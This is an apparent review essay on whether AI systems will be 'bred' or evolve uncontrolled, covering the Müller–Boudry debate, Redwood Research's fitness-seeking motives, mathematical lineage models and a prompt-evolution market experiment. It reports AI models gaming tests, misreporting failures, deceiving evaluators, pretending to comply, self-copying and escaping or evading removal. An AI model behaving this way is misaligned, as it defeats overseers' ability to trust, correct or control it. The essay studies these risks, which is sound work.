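*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher), reopened the dispute in April 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves evolve, and distinguishes two ways this might happen. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control. Cheating, parasitism and deception then appear reliably, even in populations as simple as those in Tierra, a digital world of self-copying programs.

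This is almost the same as the distinction between domestic and feral animals. The new claim is that breeding itself could become dangerous. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers have mostly bred animals and plants for traits that do not affect people's ability to control them, such as milk yield in cows. Developers, however, breed AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help the systems deceive people and escape control.

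Farmers also bred for docility, which is one reason domestic animals are easier to manage than their wild ancestors. AI developers similarly select for obedience as well as ability. If more capable models are harder to control, selecting for capability alone will produce less controllable models. If the traits are unrelated, it will leave controllability about the same. A developer who selects for both may improve both, though probably more slowly if they conflict. We cannot infer from livestock how the two traits are related in AI models.

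In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample to the idea that more capable systems must be harder to control. Decades of work by programmers have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster, but no harder to control. However, a chess program can only choose moves, so it could not escape even if it were inclined to. Agents that write code and use the internet are a better test.

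The two sides also disagree about who the breeders are. Müller and colleagues say that Boudry and Friederich write as if control over copying were centralised. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them cheaply. Even if the developer selected for docility, a social media platform may prefer versions that hold people's attention, and an attacker may prefer versions that are good at breaking into computers. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like natural selection in an ecology than breeding on a farm.

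Boudry replies that selection by many people with different preferences is still breeding. Medieval farmers each followed their own preferences, and together they produced the crop varieties of the time without any central programme. Boudry adds that because people want different things, AI systems should develop in many directions and are less likely to converge on one selfish type. If someone breeds an AI system to be addictive or to attack computers, the harm comes from that person's intentions, as it does when a tobacco company designs a more addictive cigarette.

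This is a reasonable defence of the word "breeding", but it gives little reason to worry less about misuse. Boudry and the biologists agree that people can select AI systems for harmful purposes, and that the original developer's care may not prevent this. A model that refuses to help swindlers could have a thousand modified descendants that help them. Boudry's point about many different preferences is also weaker than it looks, because people with different aims may all prefer fewer refusals.

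They also disagree about how closely present methods resemble an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that keeps an archive of AI agents, uses a language model to write modified versions of them and tests the results. The agents also get better at writing the modifications. Boudry notes that the agents' success depends largely on two sets of programming problems that people chose, so people still decide what counts as fit. That seems correct, although people can set a standard of success and still be surprised by what meets it.

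### What breeders cannot see

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's argument in July 2026, with a response. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and testing behaviour is a poor way to find rare, catastrophic failures.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model does something disastrous in one conversation in a million. A developer who tests it in 10,000 conversations has a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then hold ten million conversations with it each day, there will be about ten disasters a day. Even a developer who wanted to select against this trait could not have done so before release.

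In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts the point about testing but sees nothing new in it, because dog breeders judged animals by their looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing about genes. A dangerous puppy, though, is usually a single animal, while a flaw that the tests miss in a model is present in every instance of it. An attacker who discovers the flaw can exploit it repeatedly.

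Müller and colleagues add that AI systems are already acquiring the abilities they would need to reproduce outside human control. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They claim that these abilities could make uncontrolled evolution possible, not that evolution produced them. A feral population would also need copies that keep running, pay for or steal their compute, and pass on differences that affect how well they spread.

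Boudry thinks that someone will probably release self-copying AI eventually, by accident or on purpose, and supports a ban on releasing it. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove such systems would select for those best at evading removal, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and obedient AI systems help to find the self-copying ones.

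They also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that a deceiver in biology gains from its deception, as a moth does when its wing markings mislead a bird. In Boudry's view, a language model has no such stake, because once it is in use, its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier observation that AI companies retrain models that seem deceptive, which would mean that deception affects the next model, at least when someone notices it. Unnoticed deception could instead help a model spread. For example, a programming assistant that falsely reports success may keep a customer who would have left if it had admitted failure.

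### Models that try to be selected

Selection can act on things without goals, but an AI model might learn to pursue its own selection. A single model could learn this during training, without competing models or many earlier generations.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term "fitness-seeking" for a family of unwanted motives that centre on doing well in training and evaluations. A "reward-seeker" wants a high score on its current task. A "deployment influence-seeker" wants its present way of thinking to guide the model's behaviour once the model is in use. It would therefore have reason to hide anything that might lead its developer to withdraw or retrain it, perhaps including misbehaviour by other instances.

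The essay is openly speculative, but it starts from observed behaviour. Current models write programs that contain a test's expected answers instead of solving the problem, and they play down defects in their work. This behaviour is still rather inconsistent, and a model might do poor work just because it is bad at tasks that are hard to check. Redwood Research nevertheless thinks the pattern increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

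Boudry and Friederich object that stories about scheming AI assume what they should explain, because a model would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it were already selfish. But that selfishness could originate in fitness-seeking, since training rewards good scores and trying to score well is a simple goal that works on many tasks. Boudry and Friederich also leave aside the argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to keep running. So even if they are right that the market is a form of breeding, it could still produce models that try to stay in service. It could also favour flattering models that do not want anything.

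Fitness-seekers would be safer in some ways than a model with one long-term plan for gaining power. Developers could often satisfy them easily, and one instance might report another's misconduct to earn a reward. But a model that is easy to satisfy may also be easy to bribe. Redwood Research warns that outsiders could manipulate such a model into acting against its developers, perhaps without breaking into the company's systems.

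Fitness-seekers also try hard only where someone might check their work. A retailer's chatbot of this kind could reject every fraudulent refund in a test but become careless about refunds too small for anyone to audit. If developers release whichever model does best in tests, they may favour models that aim to score well on the tests over equally capable ones that do not, and so select for the appearance of a defence against misuse.

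### Disagreements about words and about facts

This dispute is partly about words. Hendrycks calls the market natural selection because it meets Lewontin's conditions, while Boudry and Friederich reserve the fully Darwinian label for selection that nobody guides. Whether a thousand amateur modifiers are breeders or an ecosystem also depends partly on definitions, as does whether a model without interests of its own can "deceive". A customer can lose money because of a false report however "deceive" is defined.

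Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers could test whether capability weakens control by comparing weaker and stronger models from the same lineage after similar safety training, and measuring how often each evades monitoring or resists shutdown. If the stronger models consistently did so more often, across several developers, that would be good evidence for the claim made by Müller and colleagues. Steady or falling rates would favour Boudry's view, unless the stronger models were just better at recognising tests. To help rule that out, researchers could compare the failures developers predict before release with those users later discover. This would also show whether developers are becoming less able to predict how the models they breed will behave.

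Boudry says that evidence of Darwinian deception would have to show deceptive agents outcompeting honest ones over many generations, with later agents inheriting the deceptiveness and succeeding because of it. Sales and renewal records for deceptive and honest versions that are otherwise similar could provide part of this evidence. If companies reliably found the deceptive versions and stopped building on them, that would instead support Boudry's view that domestication is working.

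Uncontrolled evolution would leave different traces, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to look for them. They would check a system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or trained adapters persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging.
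- Rewards, market performance, survival or some other pressure favours certain variants.
- It can act on its environment, for example through a web browser, cloud services or a robot.

A retailer's chatbot may have the second and fourth properties and still be far from going feral, because employees start its instances and engineers write its updates. The first property matters most for distinguishing breeding from uncontrolled selection, because people can still decide whether to run another copy of a system that has only the other four.

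Rana and Singh also want developers to record how prompts, memories, tools and model versions descend from one another, and to meet certain conditions before release. For example, a system should not be able to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and its developer should be able to revoke each variant. They call for measurable thresholds, but most of their conditions are simple prohibitions and requirements that don't specify how much variation or persistence is too much. This makes the conditions easier to enforce but leaves open how to treat a system that copies itself only when an operator has given permission in advance.

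The family records could be more useful than the prohibitions for studying defences. Combined with data on compute, they would show whether versions that resist misuse become more or less common, and whether a person decided to continue them. The clearest evidence against Boudry's view would be a group of AI systems that kept running on compute nobody had assigned to them, with inherited differences affecting which copies lasted.

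## Mathematical models of AI lineages that depend on people

Boudry and Friederich expect AI systems to become more obedient because people choose which ones to continue, while Hendrycks expects competition to undermine those choices. Mathematical models can be used to work out what would have to be true for people's choices to favour AI systems that benefit people, including systems with defences against misuse, but not to determine who is right about the real market.

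In the most detailed of these models, by Lo and Zhao, AI lineages earn resources, occasionally break down and may need people to restart them. Selection can favour lineages that help people even when this slows their own growth, but only if people can tell fairly well which systems have helped them, and only while the systems still need people's help.

### Instances, offspring and breakdowns

Lo and Zhao define an instance as the amount of compute needed to run one copy of some reference model, so a copy of a model that needs ten times as much counts as ten instances. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting about three months to a year. An instance's offspring are the instances that its revenue and other resources finance for the next cycle. If 1,000 instances earn enough to pay for 1,500 in the next cycle, each has had 1.5 offspring on average.

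The model therefore assumes that compute counts as offspring, so its results cannot justify that assumption. The results apply to real AI only if a lineage's behaviour affects how much compute it gets and its successors inherit that behaviour.

Each lineage has a heritable policy that determines what share of its instances serve people. An "aligned" instance gives up a fraction $c$ of its resources to provide a service, such as public health work or infrastructure maintenance. A "self-directed" instance puts all its resources into growth. These labels are a little misleading for commercial AI, because models usually earn revenue by serving customers. It seems best to read $c$ as the fraction of resources given up to provide benefits that nobody pays for. A defence against misuse can be such a benefit, since a model that refuses to write a scammer's letters protects potential victims but loses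 the revenue from that customer.

Most cycles are normal, and in these a self-directed instance has $m$ offspring. Each cycle has a probability $p$ of a shock, such as a flaw in the weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. A shock hits every instance in the lineage at once because they share weights and infrastructure. After a shock, instances have offspring only through restoration. The lineage can partly restore itself, which gives each instance $h_A$ offspring, and an instance that people choose to help has $h_H$ more.

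People try to help the instances that served them, but they make mistakes. They help an aligned instance with probability $s$, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. At $s = 0.5$ they in effect choose at random, and at $s = 1$ they never make a mistake. The difference between the two probabilities is $r = 2s - 1$.

Suppose that $m = 1.5$, serving people costs 5 percent of resources ($c = 0.05$), shocks come in 2 percent of cycles ($p = 0.02$), people are 90 percent accurate ($s = 0.9$), and the lineage can restore itself a tenth as well as people can restore it ($h_A = 0.1$ and $h_H = 1$). The average numbers of offspring are then:

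| | Normal cycle | After a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | $m(1-c) = 1.425$ | $s h_H + h_A = 1.0$ |
| Self-directed instance | $m = 1.5$ | $(1-s)h_H + h_A = 0.2$ |

Averaged over all cycles, a self-directed instance has 1.47 offspring and an aligned one 1.42. Selection still does not eliminate service to people, because the long-run outcome depends on how growth compounds from cycle to cycle.

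### Why selection favours high expected log growth

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simpler example. The environment rewards AI agents for completing their task in 80 percent of generations and for following rules of conduct in the other 20 percent. A lineage whose copies all concentrate on the task disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct, while one that divides its copies between the two survives either way.

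Suppose that each successful copy has three offspring and each unsuccessful copy has none. A lineage that always concentrates on the task averages 2.4 offspring per copy, while one that assigns 80 percent of its copies to the task and 20 percent to conduct averages 2.04. But the first lineage has an 89 percent chance of going extinct within ten generations. Its high average comes from the few cases in which it succeeds in every generation.

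A lineage's size after many generations is its starting size multiplied by one growth factor after another. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

$$\log\frac{N_T}{N_0} = \log g_1 + \log g_2 + \dots + \log g_T$$

Here $N_0$ is the starting size, $N_T$ is the size after $T$ generations, and each $g$ is the growth factor for one generation. Over many generations, the average of $\log g$ approaches its expected value. A lineage with higher expected log growth than its rivals therefore eventually exceeds their size by any given factor.

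The best division in the example is exactly 80 to 20. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call this "probability matching" and relate it to the Kelly criterion, a rule for placing bets. They also show that small departures from the best division cause very little loss, because doubling a small departure roughly quadruples the loss.

### How much service to people selection favours

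The same method applies to the lineages that break down. Suppose that people restore instances after shocks but give no rewards in normal cycles. If a share $f$ of a lineage's instances is aligned, its expected log growth is

$$I(f) = p\log\big[(1-s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H\big] + (1-p)\log\big[m(1-fc)\big]$$

A larger $f$ increases growth after a shock and reduces it in normal cycles. The best share is where the gain from a small increase equals the loss:

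$$\frac{p\,r\,h_H}{(1-s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H} = \frac{(1-p)\,c}{1-fc}$$

Solving for $f$ gives Lo and Zhao's result for the case without rewards:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{r} - \frac{(1-p)(h_A/h_H)}{r}$$

The share is 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1. The term $p/c$ is the value of service as insurance, which is high when shocks are common and service takes few resources. Lo and Zhao call the deduction containing $1-s$ "leakage", because people help some instances that have done nothing for them. They call the deduction containing $h_A/h_H$ "substitution", because a lineage that can repair itself depends less on people's goodwill.

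With the numbers above, $p/c$ is 0.4, and leakage and substitution each happen to be 0.1225. The favoured share is therefore 0.155, so selection favours a lineage in which about one instance in six serves people. The share changes quickly with people's accuracy and the lineage's ability to restore itself:

| Targeting accuracy | $h_A/h_H = 0$ | $h_A/h_H = 0.1$ | $h_A/h_H = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
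| $s = 1$ | 40% | 30% | 15.5% |
| $s = 0.9$ | 28% | 15.5% | 0 |
| $s = 0.8$ | 7% | 0 | 0 |

At 90 percent accuracy, the favoured share reaches zero when the lineage can restore itself about 23 percent as well as people can. Above about 41 percent, the share is zero even at perfect accuracy. A lineage above that level can still benefit a good deal from people, but serving them no longer gives it a net advantage.

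### Rewards in normal cycles

People can also reward an instance when nothing has gone wrong, for example with more hardware or money. Lo and Zhao write the reward as a fraction $B$ of an instance's normal yield and assume that people hand it out with the same accuracy $s$. Their main theorem then has three cases:

- If people choose at random ($s = 0.5$), selection favours no service at all, however generous people are.
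- If people do better than chance and $rB \geq c$, selection favours a lineage in which every instance serves people.
- If people do better than chance but $rB < c$, the favoured share is

$$f^* = \frac{p\,\big(1+(1-s)B\big)}{c-rB} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{r} - \frac{(1-p)(h_A/h_H)}{r}$$

again with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

The condition $rB \geq c$ means that an aligned instance's expected extra reward covers the whole cost of service. It resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, by which helping a relative can spread if the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost. In the example, the condition holds when $B$ is at least 0.0625, and rewards of that size favour full alignment however rare shocks are. Because shocks in the example also favour serving people, a reward of about 0.042 is enough.

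Modest rewards in ordinary times can therefore favour defences more than help after a disaster does. An operator who pays a few percent more for a well-defended chatbot, and can usually recognise one, may select strongly for defences. Selection is much weaker if the operator remembers which chatbots were well defended only after a breakdown.

Lo and Zhao do not consider accuracy below 0.5, where people would help self-directed instances more often than aligned ones. That seems the more realistic case when the person misusing a system also pays for it.

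### How fast selection works, and whether instances act alike

Selection in the example without rewards would also be extremely slow. A lineage in which 15.5 percent of instances serve people outgrows one in which none do by only about 0.2 percent per cycle. If the faster-growing lineage starts at a tenth of its rival's size, Lo and Zhao's lower limit on the expected time to catch up is about 1,140 cycles, or more than 280 years even if each cycle takes only three months. Developers redesign their models far more often than that, so what they choose to pass on would matter much more than this kind of selection. Selection is faster with rewards, since with $B = 0.1$ an aligned instance has 3 percent more offspring in every normal cycle.

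The result also depends on instances acting independently, so that some of a lineage's instances serve people while others do not. Lo and Zhao analyse the opposite extreme, in which all of a lineage's instances do the same thing in any given cycle. Such a lineage cannot reduce its risk by splitting its instances between the two behaviours. Selection then favours either full alignment or none, and with the numbers used here it favours none.

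Defences against misuse may be closer to this extreme. Every copy of a model normally includes the refusals trained into its weights, and a filter usually covers a whole product. An operator could switch a filter on for only some customers, but would be unlikely to choose them at random.

### How the incentive can disappear

In this model, selection favours serving people because the lineage needs them. This could change if the lineage spent resources on its own recovery, perhaps on backups or spare hardware. In the example, serving people takes 5 percent of an instance's resources and gives it 0.8 more offspring after a shock. If the same 5 percent spent on recovery gave it more than 0.8, selection would favour putting all such spending into recovery and none into service. The change is abrupt because both kinds of spending protect against the same shocks, so selection favours whichever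 adds more offspring for the same resources.

Growth can also weaken a lineage's dependence on people. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance can expect less help as the lineage grows, while its ability to restore itself stays the same. In the example, the favoured share would reach zero once there were about 2.3 times as many instances, which would take three normal cycles. The incentive would then be gone, although selection would take much longer to change the lineages' behaviour. Further shocks could bring the incentive back by shrinking the population, unless AI lineages can keep growing in the long run without human help.

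People may also stop choosing carefully. Finding out how AI systems behave takes effort, and everyone may benefit from the result. Lo and Zhao compare people who put effort into targeting their help with people who help at random. If both groups benefit equally from aligned AI, the careful people do worse and eventually disappear. If the careful people keep enough of the benefit for themselves, carefulness can spread, but only once it is fairly common. A few careful people among many careless ones have too little influence on which lineages grow.

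This part of the model treats carefulness as an inherited trait, so it describes changes over many human generations. Laws and institutions could change the outcome much sooner, as Lo and Zhao acknowledge. But the incentive problem also arises without genetics. A retailer that audits its own chatbots keeps much of the benefit, while someone who takes the trouble to avoid AI companies that serve swindlers gains almost nothing personally.

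### Penalties and pretence

People can also take compute away from systems that they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of lineage under such a penalty, this time without shocks or rewards. One stays self-directed. Another complies, which costs it 10 percent of its offspring. A third pretends to comply, at a cost of 15 percent, and a fourth pays 20 percent to escape, meaning that it runs outside the channels that people control. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the self-directed instances, and one in ten of the compliant ones. The table gives each kind's offspring relative to a self-directed instance that suffers no penalty:

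| Share of offspring lost as a penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

Compliance does best when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. A weaker penalty does not make up for what instances lose by complying, while a stronger one does so much damage to compliant instances punished by mistake that pretending to comply becomes the better strategy.

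If evaluators made half as many mistakes, compliance would do better than pretence even under the harshest penalty. Pretence does well partly because Lo and Zhao assume that evaluators never detect it. If evaluators caught pretenders as often as they wrongly punished compliant systems, pretending would never be the best strategy in this example. The result therefore gives more reason to worry about severe punishment based on poor evidence than about severe punishment in general. For instance, a regulator that shut down every AI service that failed a crude test for fraud prevention might mainly encourage companies to prepare for the test.

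Compliance can also disappear when the penalties end. If serving people reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5 percent per cycle and brings no reward of any kind, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 percent of its initial value over a human generation of 50 cycles.

### Whether the favoured share is enough for people

Selection may favour some service to people, but less than they need. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow faster, that self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. If the effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, at least half of all instances must be aligned for the human population to survive in the long run, so the 15.5 percent in the example would be far too little. If AI lineages can also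 outgrow people without human help, the human population falls towards zero while the AI population continues to grow.

In this model, an AI population that cannot restore itself at all is less dangerous. As the human population shrinks, fewer people remain to restore AI systems after shocks, so the AI population shrinks too and does less harm. This prevents people from dying out.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges chosen for illustration, to see how often selection would favour enough service. In their baseline, shocks came in 0.1 to 5 percent of cycles and service cost 2 to 50 percent of resources, with no rewards and no self-restoration. Selection favoured enough service in only 2.4 percent of the combinations. That rose to 36.4 percent with a reward of 20 percent in normal cycles, and to 99.7 percent when they instead used more favourable ranges for shocks, costs,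 accuracy and the required share. They note that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes. The wide variation mainly shows how much the result depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

The most drastic conclusion depends on the assumption that self-directed activity slows human population growth, which Lo and Zhao do not derive from economic or demographic evidence. Their "self-directed" category could include an ordinary translation service that spends all its revenue on expansion, and it is hard to see why this would slow population growth. The conditions under which selection favours service at all do not depend on this assumption, so they are more useful for thinking about defences.

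### Deception that attracts compute

Lo and Zhao consider a small number of behaviours that stay fixed across generations. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris of University College London considers AI programs that design their own successors, which may be very different from their parents. People cannot control which designs a program proposes. Harris defines fitness as the compute that people give a program's descendants, so he too assumes that compute counts as offspring.

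Fitness does not have to increase in this model. For example, if each program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, people have nothing better to choose. Harris therefore adds a condition called "locking". Every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a copy of itself that will only produce identical copies. A good design then cannot get lost when later designs turn out worse. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest value that any lineage can reach. After 20 generations, a locked line that triples in each generation is more than 3,000 times as large as one that doubles, if both start at the same size.

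Now suppose that a program can get compute for its descendants in two ways, by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate it. Call these contributions $f_C$ and $f_D$. Harris assumes that they add up, so that total fitness is $f_C + f_D$, and that programs develop the two traits independently. Some lineage can therefore reach, or come arbitrarily close to, the highest capability contribution $f_C^*$ and the highest deception contribution $f_D^*$ together. Writing averages with a bar, the result on average fitness gives

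$$\bar f_C + \bar f_D \to f_C^* + f_D^*$$

which is the same as

$$(f_C^* - \bar f_C) + (f_D^* - \bar f_D) \to 0$$

An average cannot exceed the maximum, so neither bracket can be negative. The sum can approach zero only if both brackets do. Average deception therefore approaches its maximum, along with average capability.

The Price equation shows that the process starts at once. If the trait is $f_D$ and fitness is $f_C + f_D$, the effect of selection on average deception in one generation is

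$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f_C + f_D,\, f_D)}{\bar f} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_D) + \operatorname{Cov}(f_C, f_D)}{\bar f}$$

Variance is positive whenever programs differ, so selection increases deception unless the deceptive programs are also sufficiently less capable. For example, suppose there are four equally common types of chatbot, one for each combination of capability that earns 1 or 2 units of compute and deception that earns 0 or 0.5 units. The deceptive share rises from 50 percent at the start to 57 percent after one generation and 90 percent after ten.

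Selection favours deception if evaluators give more compute to designs that mislead them. The chatbot does not need the stake in deception that Boudry finds missing in language models.

Much of the result comes directly from the assumption that deception attracts compute. If evaluators detect deception and withhold compute, $f_D$ is negative for deceptive programs and zero for honest ones, and the same derivation favours honesty. The model therefore gives no evidence about whether deceptive systems do well at present. It does show that selection can favour deception that succeeds only occasionally, as long as deceivers get more compute on average than equally capable honest systems. Harris also leaves out merging and partial reuse of earlier systems, communication between AIs, and any attempt by a program to adapt its designs to what people do.

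Harris suggests allocating compute by automatic, objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still learn to exploit the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators in particular. This could help with defences that are easy to measure, such as resistance to a known set of tricks for obtaining refunds. It would do less against tricks the tests' designers have not thought of.

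Lo and Zhao, in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, consider AI agents that produce several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the evaluation has the wrong target, producing more variants only makes the agents approach that target faster, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection by real results can eventually correct the error, but may take a long time. A developer with a bad test might, for example, generate thousands of versions of a chatbot and keep those that refuse the most requests containing the word "refund". The chatbot would score well but annoy honest customers, and fraudsters could get round it by writing "reimbursement".

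### Simulations of inherited beliefs

Harris's result describes what happens after an unlimited number of generations. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, instead simulates populations of AI models that each hold a set of "beliefs". Each belief has one number for how good it looks in an alignment test and another for its true value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models that do well in the test are more likely to have offspring, which inherit their beliefs.

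How closely the test result tracks true value matters most. When the two were unrelated, a quarter of all available beliefs were deceptive, and their share of the final population averaged about 35 percent over 50 runs. That share was zero when the two matched perfectly. Stronger selection brought populations to their final state sooner but had little effect on that state.

Eicher also drew beliefs from three groups, one mostly benign, one mostly neutral and one mostly deceptive. When the deceptive group supplied 10 percent of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32 percent of the final population. Part of this increase may come from how Eicher counts, because the final figure includes any harmful belief that looks good, and some of these probably came from the neutral group.

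Some simulations gave the evaluators ways to respond. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and lowered the models' average true value. Making the evaluators steadily better at recognising true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test scores fell. When Eicher combined both measures with mutation, which let models acquire new beliefs, the share fell by 8.7 percentage points and true value rose, while test scores stayed about the same.

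Eicher did not test the three measures in pairs, so two might work as well as all three. The simulated beliefs also have fixed values and act independently, whereas a real model's willingness to help with fraud may depend on how it interprets the request. Still, a developer who only adds questions about last year's frauds to a test will probably gain little from it.

### Machines that promote their own successors

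Evaluators in these models often make large mistakes, but the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) argue in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* that a market can fail even when buyers have very good information. In their model economy, machines produce both goods for people and new machines. Each machine's software determines how many copies the machine makes before it produces anything for people, and every copy has the same software. Firms decide how much electricity a machine gets, so people can still unplug it.

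In an efficient economy, each machine makes one copy to replace itself and devotes the rest of its output to consumers. A software error might then produce a machine that makes two copies. If buyers can see exactly how each machine's software works, prices can make excess copying unprofitable. Firms then give the machines with the error less electricity, and those machines do not spread. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, the new type gets as much electricity as the others and multiplies faster. In the only stable outcome, machines produce only more machines, and people have nothing to consume.

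Ely and Szentes prove that almost perfect information leads to the same outcome as no information. Before buying a machine, a buyer sees a noisy reading of how many machines its parent produced. Suppose that the error in this reading is never more than $a$, and that errors become very rare as they approach this limit. A machine that makes $h$ copies, slightly more than one, gives an abnormal reading only if the error is close to $a$. Even if buyers scrap all the copies that come with an abnormal reading, the type grows in each generation by a factor of

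$$h \times G(1 + a - h)$$

where $G(x)$ is the probability that the error is no more than $x$. At $h = 1$ the factor is exactly 1. As $h$ rises slightly above 1, the number of extra copies grows in proportion to the difference, while the chance of getting caught at first hardly changes. The factor therefore exceeds 1, and the type spreads.

For example, let $a$ be 0.1 and let the probability of an error fall steadily to zero at that limit. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives an abnormal reading one time in 200. Its type still grows by about 0.5 percent per generation, so it doubles relative to normal machines in about 140 generations. A later type that makes slightly more copies can then invade.

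The theorem covers where the market ends up, but not how long that takes. If the readings are ten times as precise, the fastest-growing type of this kind needs about 14,000 generations to double, so better monitoring could delay the problem for a very long time without strictly solving it. The proof also requires errors to become gradually rarer towards the limit. If errors close to the limit were common, even a small excess of copies would often produce an abnormal reading, and this argument would no longer show that the type spreads.

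Ely and Szentes describe machines that copy their own software onto new hardware without anyone deciding that they should, which is closer to uncontrolled selection than to today's market. But small weaknesses in a commercial system's defences can also escape notice. A retailer cannot tell from one conversation that its chatbot grants slightly too many refunds. The buyers in the model see only one reading for each machine, but a retailer with thousands of instances running on the same weights can add up a month of refunds and compare the total with that of another chatbot.

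## Experiments with language-model agents in competitive markets

In a mathematical model, researchers have to assume how a trait affects a lineage's growth, but in experiments with language-model agents they can set the payment rules and see which traits spread. In one experiment, agents earned the same for right and wrong answers, and as a result selection made them much worse at their job within 25 rounds.

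### A market that selects prompts

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim and colleagues set up populations of 20 agents that sold answers to arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each population began with 20 altered copies of one short prompt, which told the agent that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and how to submit an answer. They ran each version of the market ten times, and each run lasted 25 rounds, with a new problem in each round.

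Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer incurred a fine of 500, and tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) were free. In the other, wrong answers incurred no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. The experimenters then randomly picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite its prompt, with some variation, for a new agent.

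To break even, an agent had to get at least 80 percent of its answers right in the first market, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. At the start, agents averaged 37 percent accuracy and about 310 tokens per answer. The average agent therefore lost more than 200 units per round in either market and could be expected to last about five rounds.

The agents could not plan for any of this because nobody told them about the payments or the bankruptcies, and they had no feedback or memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either.

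But a model that rewrites prompts may tend to make certain changes, such as adding instructions to work carefully, and these could change a population without any selection. To allow for this, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version without payments. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents.

| Average over ten runs | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
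|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Accuracy, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding prompts with surviving descendants | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents descended from the leading founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The rise to 67 percent in the neutral version was not statistically significant after correction for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.117, or 0.039 uncorrected). It seems quite possible that the rewriting model is biased towards careful work, and that this explains part of the rise to 94 percent where errors cost money. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in that version than in the neutral one, though token use was not. The fall to 10 percent is more convincing, because selection had to overcome any such bias.

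In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, all the final agents descended from a single founding prompt. This never happened in the neutral version, although about two agents per round were replaced in both versions, so turnover alone cannot explain it. Agents also kept going bankrupt until the end, since the average agent still lost 60 units in the last round. In the runs where errors cost money, most agents eventually made a profit, fewer went bankrupt, and descendants of several founding prompts survived together.

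The inherited prompts are in ordinary English, so the adaptations are easy to read. Late prompts in the market that charges for tokens include "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". In the other market, late prompts include instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token-charging market even though it had no effect on an agent's income. Agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, so selection against token use also lowered accuracy. The correlation between the two traits was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. It was nearly as strong in the neutral version, at 0.78, so selection did not create it.

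The correlation comes from how the model does arithmetic. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off its reasoning mode, so it could work through a long multiplication only by writing out the steps, which used tokens. An agent whose prompt forbade this had to produce a number of up to ten digits in one go. Agents with such prompts were cheap to run, so they stayed in business and supplied the prompts for new agents, which inherited both their brevity and their inaccuracy.

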